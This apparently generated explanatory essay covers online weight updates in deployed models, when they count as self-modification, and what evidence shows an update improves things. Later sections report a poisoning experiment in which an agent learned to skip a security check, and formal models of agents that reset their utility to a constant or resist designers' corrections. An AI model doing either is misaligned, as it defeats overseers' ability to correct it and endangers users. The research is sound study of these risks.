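# Updating a deployed AI model's weights: when online learning counts as self-modification, and what shows that an update is an improvement

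## Updating a model's weights while it is in use

Online learning trains a machine-learning model on data as they arrive, so the model can keep changing while people use it. With most of the AI systems the public knows, the developer instead trains a model, releases it, and leaves it unchanged until a newer version replaces it. But some systems do keep changing in use, especially those that select advertisements and videos, and several research groups are trying to bring online learning to large language models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A system that learns this way changes partly because of its own actions.

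### One step of learning

A model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, explains that training starts with random values and adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs become useful. Deployment starts when the developer makes the trained model available to users.

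The adjustment itself is simple enough to do by hand. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts w times x for an input x, and let w be 1. For x = 2 the model predicts 2. Suppose the right answer is 3. The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and a common choice is half the squared error, which here gives ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For this loss it equals the error times the input, (2 − 3) × 2 = −2. The minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller loss: raising w from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. So the training procedure moves the weight against the gradient, and a number called the step size sets how far. With a step size of 0.1,

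new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2.

The model now predicts 2.4 for the same input, and the loss has fallen to ½(2.4 − 3)² = 0.18.

A weight of 1.5 would get this case exactly right, so the step has gone two fifths of the way. A second step with the same step size takes w to 1.32 and the loss to about 0.065. With a step size of 0.6, the first step would have moved the weight from 1 to 2.2 and the prediction to 4.4, raising the loss to 0.98. A gradient step is only guaranteed to lower the loss if it is small enough, and only on the data used to compute it. Changing the weight also affects the predictions for other inputs. If the right answer for x = 1 is 1, the model had that case right when the weight was 1, but with a weight of 1.2 it predicts 1.2, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.02.

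In a real model the gradient is a long list with one entry for each weight, but the arithmetic is the same. The update rule is the whole procedure that turns data into a weight change, including the loss, the step size and the choice of data. In the example, somebody supplied the 3. Once a model is in use, there is often nobody to do that, so the update rule has to optimise a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual proxy signals. An update can make the model more confident in its own predictions, make its answers agree across altered copies of one input, or train it to reconstruct the input or match its own provisional answers. It can also use feedback from tools, the environment or users.

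### Which changes last

The same arithmetic is ordinary training when a developer runs it before release, and an online update when it is run on a model already in use, with data from that use. The update is persistent if the system keeps the new weights and applies them to later cases. If the system restores the old weights after the case or session, the update affects only that case or session. A frozen model is the same model with online updates switched off, so it is the natural comparison for a claim that updating helped.

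Frozen models change between releases, when a developer gathers new data, some of it perhaps from users, trains the model again offline, and ships the result as a new version. Niu and colleagues distinguish this from learning in deployment by when the benefit arrives. If users get it only through a separate offline pipeline, they classify the process as training. This distinction is useful but less sharp than it seems. A pipeline that runs every few months is clearly retraining, but one that runs every few hours on data from the version in service works much like a continuous learner. Its results count as online updates under the definition above, because the data come from the model's use and the new weights go straight back into use.

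Test-time training, by contrast, usually aims to fit the model to one unusual input or one session. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines it as updating a model's weights during deployment, conditioned on the current query or session, without a curated offline phase. The survey orders changes made during deployment by how long they last: a revised answer lasts until the episode ends, a test-time weight change lasts for a session, and changes to the surrounding software accumulate indefinitely. It puts lasting weight changes under training phases. A weight change that a system makes in use and then keeps therefore falls between two of the survey's categories, which may be one reason the terms for it are so unsettled.

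Some changes to a deployed system leave the weights alone. When Claude seems to remember a user, Transformer explains, it is consulting chat information stored in a separate database, much as it would consult an attached file. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed language-model system as the weights plus a lasting state outside them that holds tools, code, memories and the like. Experience can change either part. Their example is an agent that computes response times from server logs and starts to fail when a software update renames a field in those logs. Its operators could train the weights on the new format, or leave the weights unchanged and store a small, tested piece of code that reads it. Lin and colleagues favour the stored code because they consider weight updates opaque, hard to govern and prone to catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old abilities when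 a model learns new ones). Their preference, set out in a position paper, is open to dispute, but an engineer can read or delete a stored tool much more easily than a change spread across billions of weights.

In the one-weight model, the differences come down to what the next user gets for x = 2.

| Arrangement | What happens to the weight | Prediction for the next user at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Stays at 1 | 2 |
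| Persistent online update | Moves to 1.2 and stays there | 2.4 |
| Test-time training, then reset | Moves to 1.2, returns to 1 after the session | 2 |
| Shared note in memory: "for 2, answer 3" | Stays at 1 | 3 if the system finds and follows the note, otherwise 2 |
| Periodic retraining | Stays at 1 until the next release | 2 until then |

Some designs deliberately put the memory into weights. Fast weights are weights that the designer means to change during use, alongside slow weights that stay fixed or change rarely. Give the small model a second weight f, so that it predicts (w + f) times x, with w frozen at 1 and f starting at 0. The gradient for f is again −2, and the step makes f equal to 0.2. The prediction moves to 2.4 as before, yet w has not moved at all. If the system resets f when the session ends, the learning disappears. If it first adds f to w, the learning stays. (Low-rank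 adaptation, a common method for cheap fine-tuning, has a similar layout, with a small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen base.)

Google's Titans architecture, first published in December 2024, follows this plan. According to Transformer, a small memory module changes its own weights in real time whenever it receives surprising input, while the large core model stays frozen. *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, uses fast weights to handle long texts. The model periodically stops, makes several passes over the text it has accumulated, writes the content into fast weights, and then clears the cache that held the text. It updates the fast weights using a local rule learned in training, so not every weight change during use is a hand-designed gradient step like the one worked out above.

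Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), a different group, also titled their paper *Language Models Need Sleep*. They argue that existing models cannot effectively move what they pick up in context into their long-term parameters, which in the small example would mean adding f to w. Their method adds an offline phase in which the model does this. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first distils its short-term memory into new, slower-changing parameters, then generates practice data, filters them, and fine-tunes on what is left.

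### Where models learn in use today

Persistent online updating is routine in advertising and recommendation. It works well there because whether a user reacts to an advertisement usually provides the right answer to learn from, without anyone having to label it. Even very large models can be updated this way. *LFM4Ads* (2025) describes an advertising model at the Chinese company Tencent that has 4 terabytes of parameters and whose weights change whenever a user's reaction arrives.

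*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a system that chooses advertisements for more than 400 million users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The model is small, with 160 million parameters, and an online learning module updates it continually from the logs. The advertisements that users actually saw give too little data to steer the model towards revenue, and experimenting on live users costs money, so the engineers trained a second model to estimate the value of advertisements that the first might have shown. The updates therefore rely partly on the second model's estimates. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that Kuaishou's recommender for live streams also learns continuously, from billions of interaction records a day, using a 30-second sliding window to organise the data stream. At Douyin, another Chinese video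 app, an advertising model trains on streaming data while the index of items it draws on refreshes at intervals of minutes, according to *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026).

These accounts all come from the companies themselves, and they are better evidence that the practice exists than that it helps. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), the most recent of the papers on Kuaishou, reports statistically significant revenue gains from seven-day trials, each on 5% of the traffic. But the trials compare new designs with a production system that already learns online, so they do not measure what online learning contributes. That would require running a frozen copy of the same model alongside the one that keeps learning.

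Code completion is the clearest case among language models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that the company Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its completion model and collect the data for the next step. By March 2026, Cursor was releasing updates to its larger coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Smaller firms now sell the method as a service. Inc. Russia reports that a start-up called Trajectory automatically retrains openly available models on feedback from its clients' applications, with people keeping control of the process.

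The main models of the leading developers still appear to run on frozen weights. Transformer points out that a chatbot's weights do not change when a user tells it that it did well. If the model learned from all feedback, malicious users could train it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would gradually erode its original training. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, the ability to add knowledge incrementally without losing earlier knowledge. As of early December 2026, no leading developer seems to have announced that it updates its main models from live use. This is weak evidence that none does, since a company could make such a change without announcing it.

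In the autumn, press coverage presented several results as steps in this direction. On October 27 Google publicised the sleep method of Behrouz and his co-authors, whose tests included an open model with 8 billion parameters. The method is still research, and Search Engine Journal notes that it works within a fixed architecture and human-defined training rules. On November 2 a group at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra was editing other models rather than its own weights, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that those models were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

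In a preprint released two weeks later, an open model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights with the usual training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), which found no independent replication. Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The model also worked on practice problems in a laboratory with no users, unlike a deployed system that learns while in use.

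It is not obvious that systems that learn in use update themselves, although it is natural to describe them that way. At Kuaishou, engineers wrote the update rule, users supplied much of the data, and a training program did the arithmetic. Does such a change count as self-modification, and what would the system have to contribute for it to count? The step from 1 to 1.2 used an error, an input and a step size, but no self-representation, meaning a description of the system that the system holds and can use to predict or choose changes to itself. How can a system change itself for the better without one? The step that cut the loss at x = 2 also made a correct answer at x = 1 wrong. What evidence would justify calling an update an improvement rather than drift, meaning a change that nothing has shown to be for the better?

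## When a weight update counts as self-modification

Researchers have no agreed definition of self-modification. The definitions in use are based on four criteria: which part of the system changes, what produces the change, whether it lasts, and whether the system chooses it. Kuaishou's recommender, which a training program keeps adjusting in response to users' reactions, meets only some of these criteria. So researchers disagree partly about which criterion matters and partly about what "the system" includes.

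### Which part changes

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide a learning system into three parts. The learned policy, h, turns a task into an output. In a language-model system it consists of the weights plus any prompts, memory and tools in use. The inductive bias, B, governs how the system learns h. It includes the starting weights, the training objective, the rules for selecting data, and the optimiser, which is the procedure that computes weight changes. The bias update function, U, revises B. In slightly simplified notation, one round of learning is

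new h = A_B(h, E)

new (B, U) = U(B, new h, F)

where E is new experience, A_B is the learning process under the current B, and F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts to improve it. U appears on both sides of the second line because it can revise itself as well as B.

In the one-weight model, h is the weight, and the step from 1 to 1.2 changes it. The step size belongs to B. Suppose the step size is 0.6, which made the first step overshoot, and the program has a rule that halves the step size after an overshoot and tries again from the old weight. This rule serves as U. It lowers the step size to 0.3, the weight moves from 1 to 1.6, and the loss falls to 0.02. The program has now changed both B and h. It would change U only if it replaced the halving rule, say with a trial of five step sizes, and kept using the replacement.

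Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If the agent adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, it changes h. If it revises the rule that selects its training examples so that it trains on more corrected cases of this mistake, it changes B. It might also replace the procedure that adjusts the selection rule, so that it searches over several candidate rules instead of adjusting a single rule from failure counts. That changes U, provided the agent keeps the new procedure for later rounds.

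Ordinary online learning changes only h. The weights change, but the loss, the step size and the choice of data stay as the engineers set them. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise B and U. They give a lower grade, "self-evolving", to systems that use experience to make persistent changes to their weights or memory, and a system with a fixed learning rule can still qualify for it.

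### Where the change comes from, and how long it lasts

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, focus more on the source of the change. They treat an agent as a large general-purpose model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. On their definition, the agent improves itself when signals from its own execution, such as the outcomes of its actions or its critiques of its own answers, lead to a durable change in the weights or the scaffold. The agent need not make the change itself. It may "directly implement" one by editing its own prompts or tools, or "indirectly induce" one by producing experience that an external optimiser uses to update the weights.

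A recommender easily meets this test, since users can click only on what it shows them. Ren and colleagues explicitly allow the agent to run in a stream of user interactions, and they emphasise that the agent's own behaviour shapes the data. A model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature and takes one gradient step every evening is a harder case. Its errors depend on its forecasts, but the weather would have been the same without the model. Its update uses the same arithmetic as the recommender's and lasts just as long, yet it is doubtful whether the signal comes from the model's own execution.

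In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead classify an update by what produces it: Self if the agent being improved produces it, Teacher if a separate updating role produces it from the agent's records, and Joint if both contribute. A recommender whose training program turns clicks into weight changes looks more like a Teacher case, although it passes Ren and colleagues' test.

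All three groups require the change to last, though it can still be reversible. Ren and colleagues exclude the execution state, which is the cache, plans and working notes that an agent discards when a task ends. This rules out in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues add that the system must use the revised version in later work, so an update that an operator saves but never deploys would not qualify.

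The strictest test is whether the system chooses the change. Ren and colleagues open their survey with a version of this test, describing self-improvement as a capacity to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify one's own workings, though their formal definition requires much less. Tom Everitt and his co-authors formally model this choice by having each action also select the agent's next policy. Online learners rarely choose their updates in this sense. The one-weight model, for instance, could not reject the step from 1 to 1.2. The 27-billion-weight model that edited its own weights came closer to choosing, because it produced the edits itself.

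### Change without improvement, and the choice of control data

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels: self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Software at the lowest level rewrites its own code without performing any better. Some computer viruses do this to evade detection, while their underlying algorithm stays the same. Self-improving software tunes itself towards a well-understood measure, usually with quickly diminishing returns. Recursively self-improving software also improves its ability to improve itself, and Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

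An online update that helps belongs at the middle level, where *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) places virtually all current language models and agents. A harmful update is harder to place. Yampolskiy's lowest level covers only changes in how code looks, so it excludes the step from 1 to 1.2, which turned a right answer at x = 1 into a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues define that level more loosely, as changing a system's code without necessarily improving its performance. If weights count as code, a harmful update fits this definition. The looser definition is also more practical, because an engineer who asks whether a system has modified itself often doesn't yet know whether the change helped.

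Software engineers had met a similar problem with programs that adapt to their surroundings. Under a common definition, a program is self-adaptive if it changes its behaviour in response to its context. In *A Conceptual Framework for Adaptation* (2012), Bruni, Corradini and colleagues object that almost any program then qualifies, because a single if-statement makes behaviour depend on circumstances. They instead define adaptation as the modification, at run time, of a program's control data, the data that govern how a component behaves. A component is adaptable if its control data can change at run time, adaptive if they do change in some runs, and self-adaptive if the component itself changes them.

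Suppose a robot asks for help when a load is too heavy and otherwise pushes. If the variable "too heavy" is control data, a change in its value is adaptation. If it is an ordinary variable, the change is part of the robot's normal operation. Bruni and colleagues accept that the choice of control data is arbitrary in principle. It can range from no data, so that nothing counts as adaptation, to all data, so that every change does. In *A White Box Perspective on Behavioural Adaptation* (2015), a fuller version of this account, Bruni, Corradini and colleagues leave the choice to the designer rather than the observer, and recommend choosing control data that separate adaptation from the program's ordinary work.

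The weights of a deployed model are a natural choice of control data, because answering a query reads them and only updating changes them. This is also true of Tencent's advertising model, whose weights change whenever a user reacts. On the control-data view, each of those changes counts as adaptation, however often they happen. An outside observer might disagree. The 2015 paper cites researchers who count avoiding obstacles as adaptation where obstacles are rare and as normal behaviour where they are common, and by that standard an update on every click is normal behaviour.

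### The argument for counting online updates

The case for calling a persistent online update self-modification can be put as follows.

1. The weights fix how the system behaves.
2. The running system changes its weights.
3. The change lasts beyond the case that caused it.
4. Therefore the running system makes a lasting change to how it behaves, which is to say that it modifies itself.

The claim that weights determine behaviour is too strong. Ren and colleagues explain that an agent's behaviour depends on the weights, the scaffold and the current context together. The shared note "for 2, answer 3" changed the one-weight model's answer while the weight stayed at 1. Some weight changes also leave behaviour unchanged. If the small model has two weights, a and b, and predicts a times b times x, doubling a and halving b leaves every prediction the same. The argument still holds if the premise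 is weakened to say that the weights help determine behaviour and that the update in question alters some outputs.

The claim that the running system changes the weights matters much more. At Kuaishou, the recommender ranks items and a training program computes the new weights. Bruni and colleagues discuss a standard design for self-adaptive software that has the same structure. In it, a control loop monitors a component, plans changes to it and carries them out. They call the component alone merely adaptable, and reserve "self-adaptive" for the component together with its control loop. By the same reasoning, the claim is true at Kuaishou only if the system includes the training program as well as the model.

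Whether an update counts as self-modification depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, but not every boundary seems reasonable. If the system includes the engineers, then every software company modifies itself. Yampolskiy considers a similar case, in which human scientists use steadily better software tools to build steadily better AI. He classes this as indirect self-improvement, whereas in direct self-improvement the system makes all the modifications. He doubts that the scientists' case is really self-improvement, because the scientists themselves do not change.

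It is more useful to define the system as everything that runs without a further human decision. This includes Kuaishou's training program but not the people who wrote it. Under this definition, the system modifies itself if a scheduled script starts a training run every night and installs the result, but not if an engineer does the same work by hand. It seems right, if odd, that scheduling makes the difference, because the engineer could have withheld the update, whereas nobody can withhold the script's update unless somebody has built in a check.

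A developer should draw the boundary of the system in the same place for every claim about it. A developer who counts the optimiser as part of the product when advertising that the product learns should also count it when describing what the safety testers examined. A test of the weights alone would then have covered only part of the system. The problem is smaller for Google's Titans, because any reasonable boundary would put the machinery that updates its memory module inside the model.

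Persistent updates last by definition, but how long they last varies. Some of Cursor's five-hourly updates presumably remain in use unaltered for less than a day, while a single session of a long-running agent could last for weeks. Ren and colleagues' definition requires a change to endure beyond the individual task, so it includes the five-hourly updates but excludes a weight change confined to the long session. If the purpose is to know how much a change could affect, it would make more sense to count the later cases that use it.

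### The argument from the fixed update rule

A critic can accept all three premises, once repaired, and still reject the conclusion. On this view, an online learner is a program that computes outputs from weights and revises those weights from data, and neither procedure ever changes. The weights are data to this program, just as a balance is data to a bank's ledger, and nobody thinks the ledger modifies itself when a customer makes a deposit. The update rule determined in advance how each click would move the weights, so updating them is part of running the program, not a change to it.

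In their historical account, Ren and colleagues class mid-century systems such as Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as "advanced learning systems" rather than fully self-improving ones, because their learning algorithms stayed strictly fixed. Their formal definition is broader. It allows an external optimiser with a fixed rule, so a checkers program whose results changed its later play would seem to meet its main conditions. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call it partial self-modification when a system adapts some components under a fixed learning framework, and reserve "true" self-modification for agents that can rewrite any part of their design.

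The ledger comparison would rule out too much. A system that revises B with a fixed U is also running a procedure that somebody wrote in advance. A system that revises U uses the current U to do it, on hardware that stays the same. Bruni and colleagues describe towers of control loops, each adapting the one below, and any such tower has a top. If a fixed procedure at the top meant that a system was only running its program, no computer program would ever modify itself. The critic needs some further reason to draw the line at the update rule.

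A system's way of learning can change even when its update rule stays fixed. In the earlier model that predicts a times b times x, a version with a = 1 and b = 1 gives the same answer to every input as a version with a = 2 and b = 0.5. When each is trained on the earlier example, x = 2 with right answer 3, with a step size of 0.1, the first moves to a = 1.2 and b = 1.2 and predicts 2.88, while the second moves to a = 2.1 and b = 0.9 and predicts 3.78. The same rule and data produced different results because the weights differed in a way that didn't show in any output. This also makes h and B harder to separate. Pu and colleagues separate them by function, but in a network the same numbers can serve both functions. They list the starting weights under B, and in an online learner every update supplies the starting weights for the next one.

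The fixed rule offers little reassurance to people who rely on a safety evaluation. Suppose testers certify that the one-weight model, with its weight at 1, is within 0.1 of the right answer at x = 1. After a single update, the weight is 1.2 and the model is off by 0.2. The certificate is still true of the old weight, which is no longer in use. Yampolskiy likewise argues that a safety proof holds only for the code it was written for and must be redone when that code changes, though he suspects that this would be easier for slightly modified code than for new code. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.

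This reply shows that a test's validity depends on whether the weights have changed, whatever the change is called. It does not establish that online learning is self-modification, because engineers who retrain a model by hand invalidate old tests just as thoroughly.

The critic is nevertheless right that a fixed rule is worth having, because a tester can examine the rule along with the weights. Suppose the model only ever trains on x = 2, with right answers that always lie between 2 and 3. With a step size of 0.1, each update sets

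new w = 0.6 × w + 0.2 × (right answer).

A weight that starts between 1 and 1.5 can then never leave that range. Updating a weight of 1 on the lowest possible answer gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and updating a weight of 1.5 on the highest gives 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. The tester can therefore vouch for every future version of the model without seeing any of them. If the system could raise its own step size to 0.6, the tester could no longer do this, because a first update on a right answer of 3 would take the weight from 1 to 2.2.

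### What guarantees depend on a fixed framework

Learning theory provides more general guarantees about a hypothesis class, the set of all functions that a learner could end up with. For the one-weight model, the class is every function of the form "w times x". Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, a learner given enough examples will very probably pick a function whose error on new cases is close to the lowest in the class, whatever the distribution of the data. A regret bound, the counterpart in online learning, limits how much more loss the learner accumulates than the best single function in the class would have on the same stream. A frozen copy of the starting model is one of those functions, so a regret bound also limits how far the learner can fall behind it. Wang and colleagues point out that both kinds of guarantee assume a fixed learning mechanism. If the class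 itself keeps changing, "the best function in the class" is no longer well defined.

How many examples are enough depends on the capacity of the class. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x exceeds t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single point either way, but given two points, no such rule answers yes to the smaller and no to the larger. With capacity K, m examples and a permitted failure probability δ, the excess error is at most of the order of

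√((K + log(1/δ)) / m),

leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. With 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, this comes to about 0.04 for K = 10 and about 0.32 for K = 1,000. For K = 10,000 it reaches 1, and a guarantee that the error rate is at most 1 above the best is no guarantee at all.

Wang and colleagues' main result is that a self-modifying learner keeps this kind of guarantee if and only if a single finite bound covers the capacity of every class it could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. An agent that accepts any change that better fits its current data might keep enlarging its class, with each step looking like an improvement. In their numerical experiments, a policy that let capacity grow freely ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for a policy that capped it.

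Gradient updates to a network of fixed design stay on the safe side of this boundary, since moving a weight from 1 to 1.2 only picks another function from the same class. Many changes to the update rule do too. If the class is fixed and has finite capacity, the agent can rewrite its optimiser and keep the guarantee, as long as the new optimiser still finds nearly the best fit to the training data. For optimisers that don't, Wang and colleagues show that, under standard smoothness conditions, the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is at most a constant times the sum of the step sizes, divided by the number of examples. Capping that sum therefore gives some protection even if the agent sets its own step sizes.

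Learning theory therefore draws the line in a different place from the critic. A PAC guarantee is threatened when the set of functions a system can reach grows without limit, and a system can change its update rule without causing such growth. The guarantee that the weight would stay between 1 and 1.5 was stricter because it covered every intermediate version, and a new step size was enough to break it. Whether the update rule must stay fixed depends on which guarantee is to be kept.

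Deployed systems may have little guarantee to lose. The theorems assume that examples come independently from a single unchanging distribution, but users' habits shift and a recommender's data depend on what it has shown. The bounds are also very loose for large networks. For a common type of network with W weights, Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on capacity proportional to W log W. For a million weights that is roughly 14 million, before constants, so on this estimate the formula above gives no guarantee until there are well over 14 million examples. Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that large models often generalise well anyway, and answer that hundreds of successive enlargements compound a risk that a single large model may avoid. That is plausible, but they support it only with their own experiments.

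### Hard cases

SEAL, a method in which a model generates the data for its own fine-tuning, is the clearest candidate for self-modification among language models (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models*). The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of statements that follow from the passage. A standard gradient procedure trains the model on the list, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop of reinforcement learning (training on rewards) makes the model more likely to produce the sort of self-edit that raised the score. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own data worked better than data generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

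In a further experiment, on visual puzzles, the self-edit also set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, so the model chose part of its own update rule. After the outer loop had trained the model, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before that training. The model gave no correct answers without a weight update, and a configuration designed by people did better than the self-edits. The experiment tested only 40 self-edits, five for each of eight puzzles, so the percentages correspond to 29 and 8 successes. The researchers had also selected the puzzles as solvable by this method.

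In SEAL, the same weights answer the questions (the role of h) and write the self-edits (the role of B). The outer loop, which the researchers fixed, acts as U. Zweiger and colleagues describe the weight updates as persistent, but during training each self-edit's change is used for one evaluation and then discarded, and the next round starts from weights that only the outer loop has changed. In deployment, whoever runs the system would decide whether to keep such changes.

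The table applies the tests to SEAL and the other disputed cases. A learned optimiser is a model trained to compute another model's weight changes, in place of a hand-written formula. The last column treats the weights as the control data.

| Case | What changes | Signal from the system's own execution? | Lasts? | System chooses it? | Run-time change of control data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Only the text in the context | Partly, if its own earlier answers are in the context | No | No | No |
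| Test-time training, then reset | h, for one session | Often, for example the model's own confidence | No | No | Yes, for the session |
| Nightly retraining by engineers | h, and B if they revise the method | Yes, if they train on the model's logs | Yes | No, the engineers do | No, if they swap in a new version offline |
| Updates from user clicks | h | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned optimiser in use | h, and B if the optimiser itself keeps learning | Depends on the data | If the system keeps the new weights | No | Yes |
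| SEAL | h, and B through the outer loop | Yes | If the operator keeps the new weights | In part | Yes |
| Attacker overwrites the weights | h | No | Until somebody restores them | No | Yes, but from outside |
| Attacker poisons the training data | h | Yes, though corrupted | Until somebody corrects it | No | Yes |

In-context learning fails almost every test for self-modification, but Zhang and colleagues count it, with some reason, as a way for a model to improve itself during use. Ren and colleagues explain that a language model's cache acts like a set of temporary weight changes. The mechanism is therefore closer to an online update than it looks, and the main difference is that its changes disappear. Whether test-time training followed by a reset counts as self-modification also depends on whether the changes persist.

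When engineers retrain a model nightly on its own logs, the training signal comes from the model's own execution and the change lasts. Ren and colleagues' definition does not clearly exclude this case, since it allows offline training and an external optimiser. That seems too broad, because it is more natural to say that the engineers modified the model, and a definition that excludes changes decided by humans gives that answer. An ordinary online recommender that updates from clicks also learns from its own execution and keeps the changes, so it modifies itself in Ren and colleagues' sense, but not if self-modification requires the model to choose the update or to change how it learns.

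Whether a learned optimiser's updates count as self-modification depends on whether the optimiser is still learning. Pu and colleagues assign the optimiser to B and the procedure that trains it to U. If developers froze the optimiser after training it, it changes h just as a hand-written formula would. If its training continues during use, B changes too. Someone who saw only the sequence of weight changes might be unable to tell these cases apart.

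SEAL comes closest to passing every test, and Zhou and colleagues give it as their example of a Self update. But its status depends on the model writing its own edits, which Zweiger and colleagues treat as optional. They note that a separate teacher model could write the edits for a student model. Even if the student then received the same data it would have written for itself, and its weights changed in the same way, it would no longer be modifying itself by the test of who forms the change.

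A similar distinction separates the two attacks. An intruder who overwrites the weights changes the control data from outside. Bruni and colleagues would count this as adaptation, since they leave the cause of the change open, but not as self-adaptation. An intruder who plants misleading data gets the system's own update process to make the change. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment of this sort by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both another agent and its own method of revision. Poisoned tasks led the revising agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean ones. The experiment changed instructions rather than weights, but the same difficulty applies to weights. An operator can undo an overwrite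 by restoring a saved copy of the weights, but after a poisoning, the restored copy will go wrong again if the same update process runs on the same data.

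## Systems that take their own future updates into account

A recommender that shows cooking videos today collects clicks on them and learns from those clicks tonight. Its choice of videos affects its next version, but it ranks the videos without considering that effect. A different recommender might predict how each choice would change its weights and show whatever leads to the version it rates highest. Both systems change in use, perhaps by the same amounts. Of the four criteria for self-modification, they differ only on choice. This difference matters because a system that predicts its updates could also steer them, possibly in a direction its developer never intended.

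### Actions that choose the next version

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a formal model of agents that choose how they will change. An agent's policy picks each action given everything that has happened so far, and its utility function scores how well things are going. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an action affects only the environment. Everitt and colleagues give it a second part:

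action = (move in the world, next policy).

In a variant, the second part is the next utility function, and the agent then follows the policy that is best by that function. An agent stays as it is by choosing its current policy or utility function again. The model is a deliberate exaggeration of the agent's powers, since it allows any modification at any step.

What the agent does with this freedom depends on how it values the future. In general, the value of an action is the expected sum

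u(what has happened) + γ × (value of what follows),

where u is a utility function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count for less. An agent that can modify itself may have one utility function now and another later, and likewise two policies, so this formula is ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues define three versions. A hedonistic value function scores each outcome by the utility function that the agent will have by then. An ignorant value function uses the present utility function and assumes that the present policy will go on choosing the actions, whatever the agent has done to itself. A realistic value function also uses the present utility function, but it works out what the newly chosen policy would actually do.

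Their example is a chess agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A two-game version shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the agent scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins 60% of games when it plays well and 10% when it plays carelessly. During the first game, it can either keep this utility function or switch to the constant one. After a switch, every move scores the same, so suppose it plays the second game carelessly. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the values are as follows.

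| Value function | Keep the utility function | Switch to the constant one | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | Keeps it |

The designer wants the agent to win games. The expected number of wins is 1.2 if the agent keeps its utility function and 0.7 if an ignorant agent happens to switch. With a hedonistic agent it could fall to 0.2, because the agent's new utility function also scores the first game, so the agent has no reason to play that one well either.

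Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. For a hedonistic agent, setting its utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy only moves to policies that act equally well by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, because performance is measured by the same quantity that these agents maximise.

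A realistic agent also protects a utility function that its designers got wrong. If the designers of the chess agent decide that it should sometimes let beginners win, the correction would reduce its number of wins, so the agent has a reason to prevent it under its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues list two related problems. An agent whose utility function is supposed to improve through learning may modify itself to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

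### Why the present utility function tends to survive

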